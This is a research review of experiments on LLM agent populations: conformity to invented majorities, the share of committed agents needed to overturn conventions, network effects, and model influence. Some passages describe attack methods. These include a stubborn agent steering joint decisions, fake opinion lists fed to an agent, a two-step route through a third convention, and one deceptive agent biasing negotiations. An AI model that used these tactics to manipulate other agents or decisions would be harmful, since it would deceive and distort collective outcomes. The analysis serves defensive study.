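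More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The limit separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. Five wordings of the prompt produced the same kind of curve, but β and h changed enough that rewording the prompt could move a pair across the limit. The commercial models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so the percentages may not apply to agents that reason before they answer.

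### Committed agents whose effect outlasts them

A group with two stable states can stay in the second after the influence that pushed it there is gone. For example, the equation has three solutions when β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, though these values do not describe any particular model.

| m | Share supporting the favoured option | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 95% | yes |
| −0.32 | 34% | no |
| −0.75 | 12% | yes |

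A large group that starts with more than 34 per cent support for the favoured option moves to 95 per cent, while one that starts lower moves to 12 per cent. A small group can escape the lower state by chance. Near that state, m typically swings by about 0.16 in a group of 50, and the unstable point, at 34 per cent support, is 0.43 away. In a group of 1,000, m swings by only about 0.04, so the group would practically never escape.

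Now add z committed agents for every ordinary agent. They all support the favoured option (s = 1) or all support the other one (s = −1). The ordinary agents respond to the average opinion M of everyone on the list:

M = (m + zs) / (1 + z)

m = tanh[β(M + h)].

As in the two-word naming game, when enough agents are committed to one option, the stable state on the other side merges with the unstable state and disappears. For a group stuck on the disfavoured option, this happens at z = 0.025, when about 2.4 per cent of all agents are committed to the favoured one. Moving a group from the favoured option to the disfavoured one takes z = 0.19, or about 16 per cent of all agents.

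With 1,000 ordinary agents, about 190 committed agents could drive the group to the disfavoured option. After the committed agents left, 88 per cent of the ordinary agents would still support it. About 25 agents committed to the favoured option could then bring the group back, but without them it would stay with the disfavoured option. These shares do not apply to pairwise games, where a committed agent reaches one partner at a time.

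De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary Gemma 3 27B agents. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the committed agents had gone. With "renewable energy", even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect, as the theory predicts for a pair of opinions with one stable state.

De Marzo and colleagues also report that fewer than 10 per cent can be enough for some pairs, but in their demonstration of lasting change the committed agents made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group. Their broader evidence comes from varying the number of committed agents in stages, first in one direction and then in the other. The measured tipping points agreed well with the theory on average, but the group had only 50 steps to adjust at each stage. If a step means one agent's update, as elsewhere in the study, each ordinary agent updated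 about once before the measurement began, so some of the apparent resistance to change may be delay.

Under the rule, agents respond to the opinion they see, which may differ from the group's actual opinion. De Marzo and colleagues note that a minority that posts more than others can appear larger than it is. They add that someone could influence a single agent by showing it an invented list of opinions, even if no group exists.

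### Correct answers abandoned under group pressure

Tests with invented groups go back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of several lines matched a reference line. Asch's confederates all gave the same wrong answer first, and many participants went along with it. Press reports such as Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) describe AI models abandoning correct visual judgements in a similar way. These reports draw on *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), which tested twelve open-weight models that accept images and have 3 to 34 billion parameters.

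Each image showed a reference and two candidates, A and B. The model had to pick the line of the same length, the square of the same colour or the box with the same number of dots. Bellina and colleagues kept only images on which the model gave the right answer with probability practically 1 without other participants' replies. They then added up to ten invented replies, all wrong, and recorded the probability that the model would choose the wrong letter.

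That probability rose with the number of replies in every model. For some it approached 1, while for a few of the larger models it levelled off after three or four replies, as it does for people. Conformity fell markedly if even a fifth of the replies were correct, and almost disappeared if half were. The models also conformed more when the two candidates were harder to tell apart. Greater confidence in the right answer did not consistently reduce conformity.

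Some of this conformity may come from repetition, since ten replies that contain the letter B could make a model more likely to output B. But repetition alone cannot explain why the same replies had more influence when the prompt attributed them to judges or scientists than to children or chatbots. Most models also conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer. A model may treat the replies as evidence and give more weight to some sources. That would be sensible if the sources were real, but in this experiment it led to errors because the evidence was false.

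The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested the effect of reasoning. They gave twelve open-weight models nine kinds of text question, including a written version of the line test, along with seven identical wrong answers from other participants. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3 per cent of trials without reasoning and 6.7 per cent with it. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, switched in 40.8 per cent of trials without reasoning, but none of the others exceeded 16.9 per cent.

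A single dissenter did not reliably reduce conformity in these tests. Soffer and colleagues told each model which group it and the other participants belonged to, sometimes using arbitrary names such as Group Blue and Group Green. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.7 per cent. One correct answer from a member of that group left it almost unchanged, and one from a member of the other group raised it to 21.4 per cent. In the visual test, models gave less weight to chatbots than to unlabelled participants, but models told that they were AI assistants followed other AI assistants more.

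Newer and larger models still follow invented majorities, but mainly when choosing between two acceptable answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the blank in ten sentences 100 times, then offered it pairs of words with and without a unanimous group backing the word it had chosen less often. For groups of ten members, the table gives the average increase in how often the models chose the group's word over their usual one.

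| The group's word | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One the model had also used | 49 |
| Unused, but close in meaning to its usual word | 30 |
| Unused, and partly different in meaning | 24 |
| Unused, and far from its usual word in meaning | 0 |

On average, the effect grew with group size up to five members and changed little between five and ten. No model moved by more than 2 points towards a word far in meaning. This is expected under a rule with both a majority force and a bias, since a strong enough preference outweighs even a unanimous group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model far from its first answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

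## Experiments on how few committed agents can overturn a convention

In the letter game, Flint Ashery and colleagues found one case in which a single committed agent among 48 overturned a convention, and another in which it took 16 out of 24. A committed agent in this game reaches only one partner at a time, so it should have less influence than it would on a list that everyone reads.

The experiments used the same four models as before. Groups that had agreed on Q faced agents committed to M, and groups that had agreed on M faced agents committed to Q. M is the strong convention in all four models.

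| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weak) | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Smaller minorities left the group in a mixed state, with the committed agents still playing their own letter. The thresholds of 10 per cent in the naming game and 25 per cent in the human experiments both fall inside this range, but neither would have been a good forecast for all four models.

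For three models, the strong convention took more committed agents to overturn than the weak one. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also the model whose preference for M in the earlier runs could have been chance, so it may not have a strong convention at all. Across models, however, how often a population settled on a convention is a poor predictor of the threshold for overturning it. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both settled on M in all 40 runs, yet the share of committed agents needed to overturn M was more than three times as large for Llama 3.1 as for Llama 3.

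### How one failed match spreads

When two agents make different choices, both record the mismatch. In a group of Llama 3.1 agents that agrees on M, for example, an ordinary agent plays M against a committed agent, sees Q and loses 50 points. The ordinary agent's next choice depends on how strongly the model responds to this failure compared with the earlier successes.

Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded choice probabilities for agents that had completed two interactions, and these are enough to follow what happens next. The middle column is for a group that agrees on M, and the last column is for a group that agrees on Q.

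| The agent's last two interactions | Chance of playing Q next (group on M) | Chance of playing M next (group on Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Two matches on the group's letter | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| A match, then a failure against the rival letter | 84.1% | 93.6% |
| That failure, then a failed try of the rival letter | 15.2% | 54.9% |
| The failed try, then a match on the group's letter | 0.0% | 0.4% |

In the group whose convention is M, the agent usually tries Q after its failure. Its next partner is almost certainly an ordinary agent playing M, so it fails again. It then returns to M 85 per cent of the time, which produces a match, and its record is soon the same as before. But the failed try also adds a mismatch to the partner's record, so the partner will probably try Q too.

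Whether the disturbance grows depends on how many new failures each failure causes. In the group on M, an agent that has just failed causes 0.841 failures on its next turn, on average, and 0.841 × 0.152, or 0.128, on the turn after that. Ignoring further attempts, which should be rare, the total is 0.97. In the group on Q, the same sum is

0.936 + 0.936 × 0.549 = 1.45.

Disturbances die out if this number is below one and multiply until the group has left its convention if it is above one. The group on Q doesn't need a committed agent to start the process, because an agent with a perfect record still plays M 1.1 per cent of the time. Among 24 agents, that produces about one stray M every two population rounds. This fits the zero in the first table, where Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M immediately.

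Overturning M took 10 of the 24 agents in the tipping test, although its total of 0.97 suggests that M is barely stable and that a small minority should be enough. That calculation is for agents that remember two interactions, but the agents in the test remembered five. A longer memory makes M much more stable, probably because one failure counts for less alongside four successes.

Committed agents matter mostly because they can make another agent's attempt at Q succeed. An agent that has just switched to Q gets a match if it meets a committed agent or another agent trying Q. With that match as its latest memory, a Llama 3.1 agent plays Q again 99.6 per cent of the time, so for a while it acts like an extra committed agent. As the committed share grows, attempts at Q succeed more often, and at the critical mass, agents start converting to Q faster than they return to M.

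### Wide and deep basins

Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute a convention's strength to the width and pull of its basin of attraction. The width is the range of starting states the basin covers, and the pull is how firmly the group returns to the convention after a disturbance.

To compare the two Llama 3 models, the researchers followed groups of 24 agents for 100 population rounds, starting from agreement on M, both undisturbed and with one agent committed to Q. Llama 3.1 agents strayed into mixed memories even when undisturbed, but the group always drifted back. Llama 3 agents never strayed on their own, but with one committed agent present, some briefly had memories that contained only matches on Q. A convention that looks stable can therefore be easier to overturn than one that fluctuates, so watching an undisturbed group is a poor way to judge how robust its convention is.

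For most of the models and word pairs that Flint and colleagues studied, agreement on the weak word is stable too, unlike agreement on Q in Llama 3.1, which collapses by itself.

### What the percentages depend on

In a small group, even a minority below the threshold can eventually win by chance, so the time limit matters. Most of the thresholds above are for a limit of 30 population rounds, or about 60 interactions per agent. A longer limit could only lower them. For Llama 3, the researchers instead found the smallest minority that overturned Q, then gave the minorities that opposed M the same amount of time.

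The Llama 3 agents, which produced the 2 per cent figure, also had a shorter memory than the others, of three interactions rather than five. In simulations of the naming game, a shorter memory lowered the threshold, so the table does not isolate the effect of the model. The threshold for Q is ten times as high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for Llama 3, but some of that gap may come from the difference in memory. The Llama 3 thresholds also rest on only three runs each, compared with ten for the others.

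The test for a flip also matters. Flint Ashery and colleagues counted one when 95 per cent of the last 3N interactions had succeeded, where N is the number of agents. With 24 agents, that allows three failures in 72 interactions. A single ordinary agent that kept playing the old letter would cause about six, so the group would not count as overturned even if everyone else had switched. With 48 agents, the rule allows seven failures in 144 interactions, and one dissenter again causes about six. A group that ignored its one committed agent would therefore often pass. The success rate cannot distinguish such a group from one that flipped, but the researchers also tracked how often agents produced the new letter, which can.

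This strictness may have contributed to the 67 per cent for Llama 2. Suppose 15 of the 24 agents are committed to Q and the rest still play M. An ordinary agent then meets Q in 65 per cent of its interactions. It would earn 48 points on average by playing Q and 2 by playing M, yet 15 committed agents were not enough. Either a few agents still playing M kept the group from passing the test, or the model responded poorly to its own record. Llama 2 was also the model that had trouble counting its past choices. If the second explanation is right, the high threshold reflects poor play more than a convention that is hard to overturn.

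Requiring more of the runs to flip also raises the threshold. If all ten runs have to flip, a minority needs a 93 per cent chance of success in each run to have an even chance of flipping them all. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* requires only half of 200 runs to flip. It also uses groups of 10,000, where chance plays a smaller part, so the choice of rule should matter less.

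All eight thresholds in the table are for one pair of letters. Llama 3 groups chose M over Q in every run but split 24 to 16 between F and J, so there is no reason to expect the same thresholds for F and J.

With more than two words, an attacker might also avoid a high threshold by first moving the group to a third convention. Suppose moving a group from M to Q takes 10 committed agents, but moving it from M to X takes four and from X to Q takes five. Five agents could play X until the group settled on it, then switch to Q. The four and five are invented figures, and the route works only if the group settles on X. But a test with two words cannot rule this route out, so a high threshold between two conventions does not guarantee that the group is hard to move.

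### Stubborn agents in joint decisions

Agents that work on a task together usually exchange arguments, often in groups. The structure of group encounters matters even in simple models. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a version of the naming game in which the critical mass depended on that structure.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how one agent can capture a joint decision. Their attacker sends ordinary messages and insists on its position, but cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions or change who talks to whom. In *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), an announcement from the German science news service idw, Abedini gives the example of a network of agents from different providers, where one provider configures its agent to steer the joint decision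 to its own advantage.

The researchers describe the discussion with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups. Let b_i(t) be the probability that agent i gives to some answer in round t, and s_i its belief before the discussion. Then

b_i(t+1) = γ s_i + (1 − γ) [α b_i(t) + (1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, or how strongly it holds to its starting belief, and α is the weight it gives its current belief relative to its peers' beliefs. The share of its attention to peers that goes to agent j is w_ij.

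If the ordinary agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), a single agent that never moves converts everyone connected to it, however little weight the others give it. They move a little closer to its position each round, and nothing pulls them back.

With some stubbornness, the group ends with a weighted average of its members' starting beliefs. What matters then is how far an ordinary agent's final belief depends on its peers, which Abedini and colleagues express as

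ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα).

If every agent can talk to every other, and the ordinary agents each give the attacker a weight of w, the attacker's share of the average final belief among N agents is

r = 1/N + [(N − 1)/N] · wψ / [1 − ψ(1 − w)].

With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, ψ is 0.82. The attacker then accounts for 56 per cent of the outcome in a group with five ordinary agents that each give it a fifth of their attention. It would account for 85 per cent at the centre of a star, where the other five hear only the attacker. With 100 ordinary agents that each give it one per cent of their attention, its share drops to 5 per cent, but if they each still give it a fifth, its share is 48 per cent. Adding agents therefore gives the group little protection unless each agent gives the attacker less attention.

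This model has no critical mass. With the same values, committed agents that hold 10, 20 and 30 per cent of everyone's attention pull the others 31, 47 and 57 per cent of the way towards their position. Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker dominates once its share passes one half, but its influence does not jump at that point. In the letter game, an agent must choose one word, and each choice can lead others to switch, so a convention can collapse suddenly. A threshold of 21 per cent in the letter game therefore has no counterpart in a discussion that follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

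Studies disagree about whether real discussions follow this model. Abedini and colleagues compared it with discussions among agents from several language model families, on different tasks, and found a close match. They also found that one very stubborn and persuasive agent could take over. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a poor fit because every update in the model is an average, so no belief can leave the range in which the group started. If all agents begin by giving an answer a probability between 20 and 40 per cent, none can reach 60 per cent, although one good argument might take them there in a real discussion.

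This limit matters less for explaining successful attacks than for explaining how groups resist them, because an attacker that is certain of its answer already extends the range to 100 per cent. The model cannot describe agents that work out a correct answer none of them favoured at first, or that become more opposed after hearing a bad argument. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) keeps the model but lets each agent's weight depend on the question, so the same agent could dominate one decision and hardly affect another.

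Earlier experiments on joint tasks also suggest that a small minority can sway a group, but they don't establish a threshold. Abedini and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single deceptive or selfish agent consistently biased the outcome of negotiations. They also cite Berdoz and colleagues (2026), who found that agents may fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. This makes it harder to tell whether an attacker has overturned an agreement, since there may not have been one.

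A single agent also makes up 20 per cent of a group of five, almost the share that overturned either convention among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. The results on joint tasks are therefore compatible with those from the letter game, but they are not evidence that one agent could sway a group of a hundred.

Influence also seems to work better outside the letter game when it pushes agents where they already lean. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Menczer, 2026) simulated conversations in which one model tried to make another, playing a human persona, more extreme. Reinforcing a belief the persona already held had a consistently stronger effect than promoting one it had considered unimportant. Each conversation involved only two agents, so the results show how an individual responds to pressure, not how a group would.

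### Whether small minorities can overturn any convention

Only two of the eight thresholds in the letter game are below 10 per cent, and both are for weak conventions. But a convention's strength does not by itself determine how easily it is overturned. Llama 2 groups kept their weak convention until nearly half the agents were committed to the alternative, while an eighth of the group was enough to overturn the strong convention among Llama 3 agents.

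The two lowest thresholds also belong to conventions that the groups never reached on their own. Starting from empty memories, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, so the researchers had to fill their memories to place them on Q. For the conventions that did arise in those runs, the thresholds range from 12.5 to 67 per cent. Large groups that form their own convention practically always settle on the strong word rather than the weak one.

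Groups can still end up on a weak convention in other ways. A developer may prescribe one, or may replace the model behind a group whose records come from an older model with different leanings. A handful of committed agents might then move the group to the option it would have chosen on its own, or the group might move there without any. In every model tested, moving a group away from that option took committed agents making up at least an eighth of its members.

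## Experiments that vary who talks to whom and which models take part

In the letter game, any agent can meet any other, and all the ordinary agents run the same model. Deployed systems often differ in both respects. One agent may assign tasks to dozens of others that never communicate with each other, and developers may combine one expensive model with several cheap ones. Both differences affect whether a group agrees, what it agrees on and how many committed agents it takes to change the agreement.

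### Agreement on four networks

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* placed agents on networks where each could interact only with the agents it was linked to. The populations had 1,000 to 100,000 agents, which followed the policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

| Network | Links per agent | Average |
|---|---|---|
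| Well-mixed | one to every other agent | 9,999 |
| Uneven | 4 to 100 | 8.6 |
| Nearly even | at least 4, mostly 4 or 5 | 4.8 |
| Regular | exactly 4 | 4 |

On the uneven network, the share of agents with k links is proportional to k^(−2.5), so agents with 40 links are about 300 times rarer than agents with four. The share is proportional to k^(−5) on the nearly even network, where agents with 40 links are 100,000 times rarer than agents with four.

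Populations of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ generally agreed fastest when well-mixed and slowest on the regular network. The delay was longest for QwQ choosing between "she" and "he", where agreement took 12 times as long on the regular network as in a well-mixed population. Adding a few more links removed most of the delay, and with 16 links per agent, no QwQ word pair took more than 1.8 times as long as in a well-mixed population. Llama 3.1 did not follow this order. The order was reversed for three of its word pairs, and the network had no detectable effect on three others.

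The network changed which word usually won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, both involving GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every well-mixed run and "he" won every run on the regular network. For the other pair, "tall" won almost every well-mixed run and "short" won almost every run on the regular network. These reversals became more consistent as the population grew, unlike the odd winners that chance can produce in small populations.

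### Reshuffled neighbours

A fixed network can change both how often each agent interacts and whether it keeps meeting the same partners. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a control in which the program redrew every link before each interaction. Each agent kept the same number of links, so it interacted as often as before but had no lasting neighbours.

On the regular network, reshuffling makes the population equivalent to a well-mixed one, because all agents interact equally often and each partner is in effect chosen at random. Any difference between the fixed regular network and a well-mixed population, including the reversed winners, must therefore come from repeated meetings between neighbours.

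"Old" and "young" are one of the two word pairs on which Llama 3.1 agents never agree in large well-mixed populations. On the regular and nearly even networks, every run with this pair reached agreement, even among 100,000 agents, but no run reached agreement when the program reshuffled the agents' neighbours.

Repeated meetings probably help because they make each neighbourhood behave like a small group. An agent with four neighbours meets each of them in a quarter of its interactions on average, so two neighbours that match a few times can fill much of each other's memory with one word. Small well-mixed groups of Llama 3.1 agents can agree on these words by chance, and a sparse network contains many such groups. With "less" and "more", 200 agents took an average of 87 population rounds to agree on the regular network, compared with about 189,000 when well-mixed. But only a tenth of the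 runs with 1,000 agents on the regular network reached agreement, and none did with larger populations.

For most words, agreement takes longer when models keep the same neighbours. On the uneven network, reshuffling neighbours sped up agreement in 31 of the 42 combinations and slowed it in three. The ten slowest combinations took 45 per cent less time with reshuffling. Neighbours that have settled on one word reinforce it in one another's memories while another word spreads elsewhere, much as happened in the sparsely connected human groups that named faces.

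### Committed agents on hubs

The researchers measured the critical mass among 10,000 agents with the committed agents placed in the positions with the most links, in those with the fewest, or at random. The table shows the median critical mass on the uneven network across all models, all word pairs and both directions of change. The last column is calculated from the numbers of links.

| Position of committed agents | Critical mass | Average links | Share of places in interactions |
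|---|---|---|---|
| Most links (hubs) | 3% | 55 | about 16% |
| Random | 16% | 8.6 | about 16% |
| Fewest links | 35% | about 4 | about 16% |

Hubs are effective because they interact so often. If the program picks a link at random for each interaction, an agent with k links takes part in 2k/8.64 interactions per population round, where 8.64 is the average number of links. That is about 13 interactions for a hub with 55 links and one for an agent with four. A committed group's share of all the places in interactions is its share of the agents, multiplied by its average number of links and divided by 8.64. For the hubs, whose unrounded critical mass is 2.6 per cent, this gives

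2.6% × 55 / 8.64 ≈ 16%.

So the committed agents win at about the same share of interactions, whether that share comes from a few hubs or from a third of the population. The nearly even network also fits this explanation, since its medians of 6, 13 and 15 per cent all correspond to about 13 per cent of interactions.

The advantage would be smaller if hubs were less active. If the program picked an agent at random and then one of its neighbours, a hub with 55 links would take part in about 7 interactions per round instead of 13, so more hubs would have to be committed to reach the same share. Estimating the risk to a real system would therefore require knowing how many messages each agent exchanges as well as how many contacts it has.

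In every condition, overturning a convention took no more committed agents when they were placed at hubs than when they were placed at random, and no more at random than in the positions with the fewest links. But for Llama 3.1's weak conventions, position made no detectable difference. Between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn six of the nine that could last on their own. Agreement on "her" (against "his") and on "short" (against "tall") collapsed without any committed agents.

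At the other extreme, populations of QwQ that had agreed on one of the words "gay" and "straight" kept it until 99 per cent of the agents were committed to the other, or 98 per cent if the committed agents occupied the hubs. The few uncommitted agents left kept using their word even though they hardly ever met anyone else who used it. They resisted because QwQ barely responds to its record, which means it is not coordinating with its partners at all.

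The researchers also compared networks with the committed agents in random positions. The table gives the median critical mass for each model.

| Model | Strong convention, regular network | Strong convention, well-mixed | Weak convention, regular network | Weak convention, well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
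| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, a test in a well-mixed population overstates how robust a convention would be on a sparse network. A likely reason is that the committed agents are unevenly spread. If 13 per cent of agents are committed, about 8 per cent of the agents on the regular network have at least two committed neighbours out of four. These agents encounter the new word in at least half of their interactions, switch to it and then pass it on to their other neighbours. In a well-mixed population, every agent encounters the new word in only about 13 per cent of its interactions. This cannot be the full explanation, since Llama 3.1's strong conventions were harder to overturn on the regular network, a result the study does not explain.

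### Clusters, memory and the choice of partners

These large networks link agents at random, so they contain few tight clusters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested clusters directly in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), using 16 live agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every agent had three neighbours and chose among ten letters, with the same points as in the letter game. The researchers compared eight networks. Four linked agents widely, and the other four had tighter clusters or longer paths between agents. The researchers also varied how many interactions agents remembered, and ran each population for 100 population rounds.

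| Memory length | Rounds to settle, widely linked | Rounds to settle, clustered | Final match rate, widely linked | Final match rate, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 58 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 38 | 12 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A population counts as settled when the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which may be well above one. Longer memory made the clustered networks settle sooner, but with different clusters using different letters. It also left more letters in use on both kinds of network. Agents that connected different parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents did, because they encountered conflicting letters.

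A high match rate is weak evidence that a whole group has agreed. In the clustered networks with a memory of ten, nearly nine in ten interactions succeeded while several letters were still in use. It is unclear whether these divisions are permanent. In the larger study, groups eventually agreed on every network for 42 combinations of model and word pair, but that study allowed up to 100,000 rounds and only two words.

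The result may not be specific to Gemini. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the Gemini agents' records to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and each model picked the same letter as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. A rule of picking the letter most used by recent partners also fitted the Gemini agents' choices better than a rule of repeating whichever letter had earned the most points.

Links can also depend on what agents do. In Saab and Abdallah's *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), a program chose the pairs for each round. Ten agents running four small models chose among ten meaningless labels. Under one rule, the program paired only agents that had given the labels similar probabilities in the previous round. Some agents then had no suitable partner and sat out, so the researchers added two controls. The table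 covers runs in which agents remembered three or ten interactions.

| How the program chose pairs | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Only agents with similar preferences | 21 of 126 |
| The same agents in each round, paired at random | 31 of 126 |
| The same number of pairs, with all agents eligible | 78 of 126 |

Most of the improvement came from spreading the interactions over all ten agents. Under the similarity rule, the longest any agent went without a partner averaged 133 of the 200 rounds, compared with 20 when all agents were eligible. But similarity can keep a group divided even when everyone takes part. When the program paired all ten agents in every round and made the pairs as similar as possible, no run reached full agreement.

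Agreement also didn't always last. Across 72 runs with memory and without the similarity rule, groups of Qwen2.5-14B agents always reached agreement at some point and then lost it, while groups of the larger Qwen2.5-32B lost it in only three. The smaller model gave far more weight to the latest interaction. When shown two records of one label followed by one of another, it favoured the latest label 92 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the larger model. A single stray choice can therefore disturb a group of the smaller model much more easily.

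### Why one study finds that the network does not matter

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, but the study measures confidence in a claim, not a choice between words. Each agent gives a probability that a statement is true, hears another agent's probability and revises its own. Dhayalkar describes the revision by the weight

λ = (new − old) / (peer − old).

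An agent that moves from 50 to 65 per cent after hearing 80 has gone halfway to its peer's position, so its weight is 0.5. Models of averaging require weights between zero and one. But the eight small language models that Dhayalkar tested often moved past their peer's position (a weight above one), and in 5 to 24 per cent of the exchanges with a clear disagreement they moved away from it (a weight below zero).

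Their average confidence also drifted. If each round raises a population's average by two percentage points, whoever talks to whom, a population that starts at 30 per cent will be close to certainty after 35 rounds on any network. In simulations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final average confidence. In live groups of 12, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

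The findings conflict less than the title suggests. In the word game, too, the network seldom changed which word a population settled on. In 40 of 42 combinations, the same word usually won. The network mainly affected how long agreement took and how many committed agents were needed to overturn it. Average confidence after 30 rounds doesn't measure either of these effects.

Committed agents also worked differently in Dhayalkar's simulations. Holding up to 10 per cent of the agents at 95 per cent confidence moved the final average by at most 15 points, though it often prevented agreement. The difference probably arises because confidence, unlike a choice of word, can settle between two positions. The conclusion that the network does not matter therefore applies to the average confidence of models that drift, which had at most 9 billion parameters in these tests, and does not extend to conventions.

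### Which model's label wins

Members of groups that mix models may differ in influence even if none of them is committed. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Tanaka's version of the naming game, which awards no points. Each population had 24 agents from three models of one family, such as eight copies each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and its agents' memories initially contained only that label, repeated 20 times.

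In all seven model families, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. The labels were meaningless and the researchers rotated them among the models, so no label had an advantage of its own. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78 per cent of 108 runs, compared with the third expected if all three models had equal influence.

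With only two models, the larger one won 67 to 83 per cent of runs in the four families tested. When the researchers combined three models of nearly equal size from different families, Gemma 4 31B won 39 per cent of runs, Qwen 2.5 32B 36 per cent and Qwen 3.5 27B 25 per cent. A clear winner thus seems to require a substantial gap in size or ability.

Memory length also matters. In populations of 24 Gemma 4 agents, the largest model won 83 per cent of runs with a memory of 20 but only 42 per cent with a memory of six. With 36 runs, 42 per cent is within the range of chance. The starting labels soon drop out of a short memory, and the largest model loses most of its advantage when they do.

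### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly a model favours whatever is most common in its memory. If label k makes up a share m_k of an agent's memory, the agent says it with probability

m_k [1 + w (m_k − Σ_l m_l²)],

where w is the model's assertion strength. At w = 0, the agent says each label exactly as often as its memory contains it. With two labels and a memory that is 60 per cent one of them, the agent says the common label 60 per cent of the time at w = 0, 72 per cent at w = 2.52 and 77 per cent at w = 3.44.

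This gives a model with a high w an advantage because its agents start with only their own label in memory. When other labels arrive, these agents keep saying their own more consistently than other agents do, so their label reaches more listeners. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the cause is in-context learning, which larger models tend to be better at.

They describe the whole population with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. Let x_k be label k's share of what the population says, and w_k the assertion strength of the model that started with it. Then

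dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²).

One unit of τ is the time it takes to replace a whole memory, about 20 population rounds here. A label grows if w_k x_k is above the average for everything the population says, which is the sum on the right. A larger share and a stronger model both help a label grow.

The Gemma 4 models have estimated strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. Each share starts at one third, so the initial average is (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52)/9, or 1.017. The table shows one step of length 1 at the initial rates.

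| Model | w | w × 1/3 | Rate of change | Share after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.44 | 1.147 | +0.043 | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 3.19 | 1.063 | +0.016 | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.52 | 0.840 | −0.059 | 27.4% |

With the new shares, the rate for the largest model's label doubles to 0.087, because the label now has a larger share as well as the strongest model's support. A modest difference in w can therefore decide the outcome. In a real run, chance can still reverse such a small early lead, so the largest model's label doesn't always win.

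The equation describes the runs better than it explains them. Minegishi and colleagues estimated w from the same runs whose winners it is meant to explain, and they call the agreement a consistency test, not a prediction. Among the commercial models, their method could not distinguish the strongest from the middle one. The equation also assumes that a label always spreads with the strength of the model that started with it. But once a label has spread, other models say it too, and a strong model will reinforce a weaker model's label if that label fills its memory. When the researchers corrected for this, the equation no longer indicated which label would win.

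### Influence without an adversary

No agent in these populations was committed to its label or prompted to promote it. Even the strongest model's agents began to use other labels early in a run. A developer who adds a stronger model to a group could therefore change the group's conventions without anyone intending it.

It is unknown how many agents this would take, because each model always made up an equal share of the population. The replicator equation gives a rough estimate. With two labels, the stronger model's label grows if its share exceeds w_weak / (w_weak + w_strong). The largest Gemma 4 model would therefore need more than 42 per cent of the population against the smallest. For Qwen 3.5, where the strengths are 2.91 and 0.22, the threshold is only 7 per cent. The Qwen figure is lower than many of the critical masses for committed agents, but nobody has tested the prediction.

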